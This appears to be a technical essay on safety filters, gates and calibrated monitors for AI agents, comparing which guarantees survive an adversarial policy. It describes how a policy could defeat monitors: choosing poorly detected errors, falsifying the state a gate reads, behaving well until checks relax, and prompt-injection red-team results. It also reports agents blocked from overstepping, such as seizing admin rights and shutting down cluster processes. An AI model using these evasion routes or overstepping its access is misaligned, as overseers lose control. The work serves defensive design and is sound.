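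When an agent delegates work to another agent, auto mode checks the assignment before the second agent starts, applies the same order of decisions to each of that agent's actions, and reviews its record when it finishes. The final review can only add a warning to the report, because the actions have already taken effect.

An approved action can also trigger others that the gate does not check. For example, when an agent pushes a change to a shared repository, an automated system may build and publish the program without going through Claude Code. The push may then be the last point where the gate can prevent harm, so auto mode blocks a push, and even the commit before it, if the change would send secrets elsewhere once the automated system runs it.

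## Which guarantees survive an adversarial policy

If its assumptions hold, an exact safety filter keeps a system out of its failure set whatever the policy proposes, so its guarantee covers adversarial policies. One assumption is that the policy affects the system only through its proposals. This is realistic for a robot's motion planner, but an AI agent may be able to edit the files its gate reads to determine the state. A monitor's miss rate is measured on one collection of unsafe actions, so it may not hold for an adversarial policy that chooses others.

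### Assumptions within the policy's reach

The filter needs the true state of the system. Suppose an AI assistant makes purchases from an account and keeps the ledger from which the gate reads the balance. If the assistant occasionally makes a mistake in the ledger, the gate will sometimes approve a purchase it should have blocked. If the assistant is adversarial, it can write any balance in the ledger, and the check no longer protects the account, so the gate should get the balance from the bank instead.

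If an agent only makes mistakes, a gap in the filter's model of consequences matters only when the agent reaches it by accident. Engineers can estimate from past runs how often that happens and may decide to accept the risk. An adversarial policy can seek out the gap, so a low frequency in past runs doesn't make the filter safe against it. Baheri and Wei's stricter filter withstood an adversarial controller because it did not assume that actions missing from the logs were safe.

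The failure set also has to be complete. If the designer listed overdrafts but not the disclosure of bank statements, the filter will permit the disclosure. An assistant that only makes mistakes might never disclose a statement, but an adversarial one can do any harm the designer left out. The proof would still be correct, because it covers only the listed states.

Finally, the fallback has to work from the state in which it takes over. An exact filter checks this before each action, so the policy cannot use approved actions to move the system beyond recovery. If recovery needs a backup, for example, the state should include whether the backup exists, so that the filter blocks its deletion. The policy can still prevent recovery if it acted before the filter was running or can bypass the filter. Defer-to-trusted has no such check, so an adversarial policy can influence how bad the situation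 is when the trusted model takes over.

### Putting the filter on separate hardware

Control engineers have already had to extend safety filters to handle hostile controllers as well as faulty ones. In the Simplex architecture, an early filter design, a complex main controller runs the machine, and a decision module switches to a simple safety controller when the machine nears an unsafe state. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original design protects only against faults in the main controller. The decision module and the safety controller must still run correctly, and malware on a shared computer could prevent that.

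This threat became more than theoretical with the discovery of Stuxnet, a computer worm that infected industrial controllers and damaged the machines they ran. In one case, motors that normally ran at 807 to 1,210 hertz received commands to run at 1,410 hertz and then at 2 hertz, while the information operators saw indicated that everything was working correctly.

System-Level Simplex, an existing version of the architecture, already ran the decision module and the safety controller on a separate chip. *S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) used this separation to protect machines from malware, assuming the chip itself could be trusted. Malware with full administrator rights on the main computer could replace the main controller, but the decision module would still block any command from which the safety controller could not recover. The prototype kept an inverted pendulum upright. It also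 included an intrusion detector, but the pendulum would stay safe even if the detector missed the malware.

Mohan and colleagues' design assumes that only authorised engineers can reach the chip, and that the control software changes rarely and never remotely. Developers of AI agents update their software often and over the internet, so a similar gate would need a protected way to receive updates. The agent must not be able to write to the gate's code, settings, records or recovery tools. It must also have no credentials that work without the gate.

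### A safety game that includes people

An agent can cause harm through a person who acts on its advice. Bajcsy and Fisac apply safety-filter theory to this case by treating the person's behaviour as the disturbance. They describe the interaction as a game in which the AI system tries to prevent failure and an imaginary opponent picks the most harmful thing the person might do at each step.

Let $z_t$ be the AI system's information about the situation at step $t$, and let $\ell(z_t)$ be a safety margin that is negative in the failure set. The value of the game is

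$$V(z_0)=\max_{\pi}\ \min_{h}\ \min_{t\ge 0}\ \ell(z_t),$$

where $\pi$ ranges over the AI system's policies and $h$ over the ways the person might behave. If $V(z_0)\ge 0$, some policy can prevent failure however the person responds.

The opponent can choose only from responses that the designer considers possible in the situation, a limit that Bajcsy and Fisac call the predictive action bound. Suppose an account holds 100 euros, a bill of 30 is due tomorrow, and the user also spends from the account. If the bound limits the user's spending before the bill arrives to 20, the filter can approve up to 50 in purchases by the assistant. If the user might spend any amount, no balance is safe, because the user alone could overdraw the account. The bound may exclude reckless behaviour, such as knowingly causing harm.

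Bajcsy and Fisac's theorem has the same form as the original one. If the monitor approves the fallback at the start, the filter prevents failure for every task policy of the AI system and every human response within the bound. The theorem covers an assistant that gives the worst possible advice, but not one that persuades the user to spend 60 euros when the bound allows for 20. A designer who bases the bound on how people behave around well-meaning assistants may therefore set it too tightly.

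The theorem also applies to the failure set that the AI system infers, which may differ from the true one. A car can detect a collision, but a chatbot may not detect that a remark has hurt someone. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest several ways to define the set, including designer-written rules, common sense extracted from a language model, and user feedback, but each can leave gaps.

The guarantee also depends on where the information $z_t$ comes from. In the implementation that Bajcsy and Fisac sketch, one part of the AI model encodes the conversation and another part, the task policy, chooses the reply. The filter uses the same encoding, so its guarantee holds for any way of choosing replies but doesn't cover an encoding that misrepresents the conversation. If the whole model is untrusted, the filter needs an encoding from another source.

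Bajcsy and Fisac also expect learned components to limit such filters to statistical assurances for the foreseeable future. Those assurances depend much more on how the policy behaves.

### When the policy chooses its errors

Suppose that 95 per cent of an agent's ordinary errors are of a kind that the monitor misses 1 per cent of the time, and the other 5 per cent are of a kind that it misses 40 per cent of the time. The average miss rate is

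$$0.95\times 1\% + 0.05\times 40\% = 2.95\%.$$

This figure is accurate for an agent that keeps making the same mix of errors. If a policy makes only the second kind, the same monitor misses 40 per cent of them. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of three unsafe proposals gets through rises from 9 to 78 per cent.

If errors of kind $k$ make up a share $w_k$ of all errors and the monitor misses a fraction $\beta_k$ of them, the average miss rate is $\sum_k w_k\beta_k$. The shares $w_k$ depend on the policy, so an adversarial policy can change them. The tightest upper bound on the average miss rate that holds for every mix of errors is the largest $\beta_k$. A policy with no information about the monitor would find the kind with the highest miss rate only by chance, but a designer can seldom be sure how much information a policy has.

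The worst miss rate is also hard to measure. Among 100 ordinary errors, only about five would be the kind the monitor detects poorly. If it missed two of those five, its true miss rate for that kind could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 85 per cent.

A designer can do better by calibrating a threshold for each kind of case separately and using the strictest one. A target of 5 per cent then requires at least 19 examples of every kind. The bound holds for any mix of the listed kinds if the examples of each kind are representative. It does not cover unrecorded kinds, and the policy may still favour the hardest-to-detect cases within a kind.

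### The loss of exchangeability

Conformal calibration fails against an adversarial policy for the same reason. Its guarantee relies on exchangeability, which makes the next unsafe action's score equally likely to take any rank among the scores of the calibration examples. A policy that favours actions the monitor scores low makes low ranks more likely, and the calculation doesn't limit how much more likely.

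This can happen even when the policy isn't hostile. In *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, Mittal and Gupta (2026) studied an AI model that predicts what a robot arm will observe after its next movement. They calibrated prediction ranges on a sample of recorded movements in which small ones were more common. The ranges were meant to contain the true result 90 per cent of the time. The researchers then kept the model and the robot the same and changed only the mix of movements, testing the ranges on samples in which large ones were more common.

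| Difference between the two mixes | Results within the range, no correction | Results within the range, corrected for the known change |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.2% | 90.2% |
| 25% | 81.6% | 90.5% |
| 46% | 69.0% | 91.8% |
| 64% | 55.0% | 91.0% |

The first column gives the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two mixes assign to any one event. The correction gives more weight to examples that have become more common, so if the new policy makes a certain movement twice as often as the old one, each example of that movement counts double. This weighting reduces precision. At the largest shift, the 500 calibration examples gave only about as much precision as 73 equally weighted ones.

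The correction worked nearly as well when Mittal and Gupta estimated the weights from samples of both mixes. But it needs either a known change or representative samples of the new behaviour, and an adversarial policy might behave differently during sampling. The old policy must also have had some chance of taking every action that the new one takes, because reweighting the old examples can't represent an action that never appears in them.

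Other repairs have similar limits. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) distinguishes methods that reweight examples in advance from methods that respond to adversarial shifts afterwards. Responding afterwards can keep the error rate near a target over a long series of predictions, but the first few misses may already have let the agent empty the account. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) proves that conformal prediction can in theory be extended to any joint distribution of the data, but says that the most general version is exceedingly impractical to compute. A gate has the further problem that nobody knows the distribution of an adversarial policy's actions.

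Deploying the gate can change the distribution. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) studies cases where people adapt to a predictor, so a guarantee that held before deployment may not hold afterwards. The paper's proposed guarantee applies once the predictor and people's behaviour have stabilised. An adversarial policy could keep changing, or cause harm before that happens.

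### A bound for changes to what the judge sees

Ray proves a bound for one kind of adversary. It can alter what the judge sees, within some limit, but it cannot alter the proposed action or whether that action is unsafe. Let $\eta$ be the largest rise in the miss rate that such an adversary can cause at any threshold. Conformal calibration for a horizon of $H$ actions holds the average miss rate at $\delta/H$ per action, so the adversary can raise it to at most $\delta/H+\eta$. Adding this up over the episode gives

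$$P(\text{unsafe episode}) \le \min\{1,\ \delta+H\eta\}.$$

With $\delta=.05$, $H=20$ and $\eta=.01$, the bound is .25, because a rise of one percentage point per action adds 20 points over the episode. The true risk can come close to this. If every proposal is unsafe, errors are independent and the miss rate is 1.25 per cent, at least one unsafe action gets through in 22 per cent of episodes. Allowing five tries per action would raise the bound to 1, since an episode could then contain 100 proposals.

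The designer can restore the bound to $\delta$ with a stricter threshold, calibrated to a miss rate of $\delta/H-\eta$ to leave room for the adversary's contribution. This is possible only if someone has verified that $\eta$ is below $\delta/H$. In the example, $\delta/H$ is .0025, so an $\eta$ of .01 is four times the limit.

If $\eta$ were .001, the target would be .0015 per action. Calibration would then need at least 666 unsafe examples, up from 399, and the bell-curve monitor from the earlier example would block 26 per cent of safe actions, up from 21. Verifying $\eta$ is harder than collecting the extra examples and accepting the extra blocked actions. Each attempted attack shows only that $\eta$ is at least as large as the rise it caused, so no number of failed attacks establishes an upper limit.

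Ray's experiment suggests that $\eta$ can be large. A small change to what the judges saw, fixed in advance, raised the miss rate by .2 to .6 for 8 of 11 judges, with no clear rise for the other three. A rise of .2 means seven more misses among the 35 unsafe items tested, and is 80 times the example's whole budget of .0025 per action. But Ray measured the effect at only one threshold, and the judges might be affected less at the stricter thresholds that calibration selects. The result therefore doesn't establish whether a gate built on these judges could be robust.

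Ray shows that guaranteeing no misses can require stopping the agent altogether. If an adversary can give unsafe actions any score that a safe action could get, a gate that uses only the score has to block everything to avoid misses.

The bound also doesn't account for how the policy chooses its actions. It assumes that the unsafe actions are exchangeable with the calibration examples before the adversary changes anything. A policy that switches to the kind of error missed 40 per cent of the time breaks this assumption without altering the judge's input. A designer could use 40 per cent as the miss rate for every action, but the sum would pass 100 per cent at the third action, and the bound would then guarantee nothing.

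None of this affects a gate that enforces an exact rule on trusted data, such as the daily spending cap.

### Hardening auto mode

Testing against deliberate attacks can still show whether a monitor is improving. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to test auto mode's classifier with synthetic attacks in a two-week pilot. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects. Apollo then repeated the test and included attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

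The miss rate across all attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. On unseen attacks, the new classifier caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2 per cent of those the old one had caught. The improvement on unseen attacks is more informative because Anthropic could not have tuned the classifier to them.

The 7 per cent miss rate is an average over Apollo's attacks. Anthropic warns that it is not the miss rate on real traffic, since the attacks were more malicious than anything its agent would do unprompted. It is also not an upper limit for an adversarial policy, because the classifier presumably misses some attacks far more often than others. Even at 7 per cent, if errors are independent, at least one of three unsafe proposals would get through 20 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent before the changes.

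Anthropic commissioned another test, from a firm called Trajectory Labs, that measured agents and gates together. It covered 72 scenarios in which planted text tried to make an agent take harmful actions, with ten attempts at each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09 per cent succeeded against the latest Claude models without that gate, so it had very little to stop. The effect of a gate is easier to see with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19 per cent of the time with full access and 5.8 per cent with Auto-review. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review, to which these results may not apply.

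These attacks were developed against an earlier Claude model, so they also don't show what an attacker could achieve by developing attacks directly against one of the tested systems.

### Whether worst-case planning makes gates too strict

Planning for the worst can leave a machine unable to do anything useful, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. If a robot assumes that every pedestrian might step into its path, it may find no safe way through a crowd. Hsu and colleagues trace the problem to filters that assume the worst about everyone nearby, and Bajcsy and Fisac agree that this assumption often makes machines overcautious even when people behave normally. Gates on agents can also be overcautious. The stricter gate in Ray's live test blocked 78 per cent of calls.

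The freezing robot problem comes from worst-case assumptions about the robot's surroundings, which are separate from assumptions about its policy. An exact filter on an assistant's spending already allows for every policy. This does not make it more restrictive, because it would have to block the same purchases from a well-meaning assistant. It becomes more restrictive only when the designer allows for a larger bill. There is therefore little reason to assume a well-behaved policy for rules that a gate can check exactly.

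The objection is much stronger for monitors that sometimes err. Guarding against an adversarial policy means lowering their threshold for blocking an action, which stops more safe actions. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed unsafe action would do and how likely the policy is to be adversarial.

One compromise is to adjust the assumptions to the behaviour observed so far. Hsu and colleagues describe robots that plan for a narrower range of human movements when people behave predictably, and note that these robots' safety filters usually lose their guarantee of permanent safety without further assumptions about the people. Doing the same for an agent's policy would be riskier. A gate that relaxes after a hundred harmless actions relies on the next one being similar, and an adversarial policy could behave well until the gate relaxes.

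Hsu and colleagues argue that a guarantee states the conditions under which a system will avoid a specified class of failures, and that a designer can choose conditions the system is likely to meet. They say some critics misunderstand this when they object that worst-case methods demand absolute safety, which no real system can achieve. Their argument answers that objection, but it doesn't settle how pessimistic the conditions should be. They expect that question to become a priority for engineers and regulators of machines that work among people.

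In August 2026, Anthropic reported that auto mode had stopped agents inside the company from publishing an internal report on a public site, from shutting down processes across about two thousand units of a computing cluster, and from taking full administrative control of a cloud account when the task required only read access to billing. Overeagerness could explain all three attempts, so they are better evidence for protecting strongly against errors than for assuming that the model is hostile.

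Prompt injection is a good reason to plan for an adversarial policy, at least for agents that read web pages or incoming email. An agent that works only on files its user wrote is much less exposed, and a designer might reasonably accept a calibrated miss rate for it. The case for strictness also depends on the action. An irreversible payment justifies many more false blocks than an edit the user can undo.

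### The guarantees compared

In the table, "holds" means that the guarantee follows from the assumption in the last column.

| Guarantee | Erring policy | Adversarial policy | Assumption needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact safety filter: the system never fails | Holds | Holds | True state, correct model, valid monitor, complete failure set, safe start and working fallback; the policy cannot alter or bypass the filter |
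| Exact gate: no run breaks a rule such as the spending cap | Holds | Holds | Trusted records, a rule that covers the harm, and no route around the gate |
| Human–AI safety filter: no failure through a person's responses | Holds | Holds | Responses stay within the bound; the encoding and the inferred failure set are reliable |
| Filter that permits a small probability of failure | Holds | Holds only if the designer made the filter safe for every policy, which blocks some acceptable behaviour | The distribution of disturbances is correct and the policy cannot influence it |
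| Measured average miss rate | Holds for similar errors | Fails: the rate can rise to that of the worst kind of error | The mix of unsafe actions stays the same |
| Conformal calibration: risk of an unsafe episode at most $\delta$ | Holds on average | Fails | Unsafe actions are exchangeable with the calibration examples |
| Ray's bound: risk at most $\delta+H\eta$ | Holds on average | Holds only against limited changes to what the judge sees | A valid upper limit on $\eta$; unsafe actions otherwise exchangeable |
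| Stricter threshold: risk at most $\delta$ | Holds on average | Holds only against the same changes | A verified $\eta$ below $\delta/H$; unsafe actions otherwise exchangeable |
| Defer-to-trusted: the trusted model prevents failure after a flag | Holds only if recovery is still possible | Holds only if recovery is still possible, which the policy can influence | The gate checks before each action that the trusted model could recover |
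| Resampling: accepted actions are mostly safe | Holds if most proposals are safe | Fails: every accepted action may be unsafe | The policy often proposes safe actions, or the monitor never misses |
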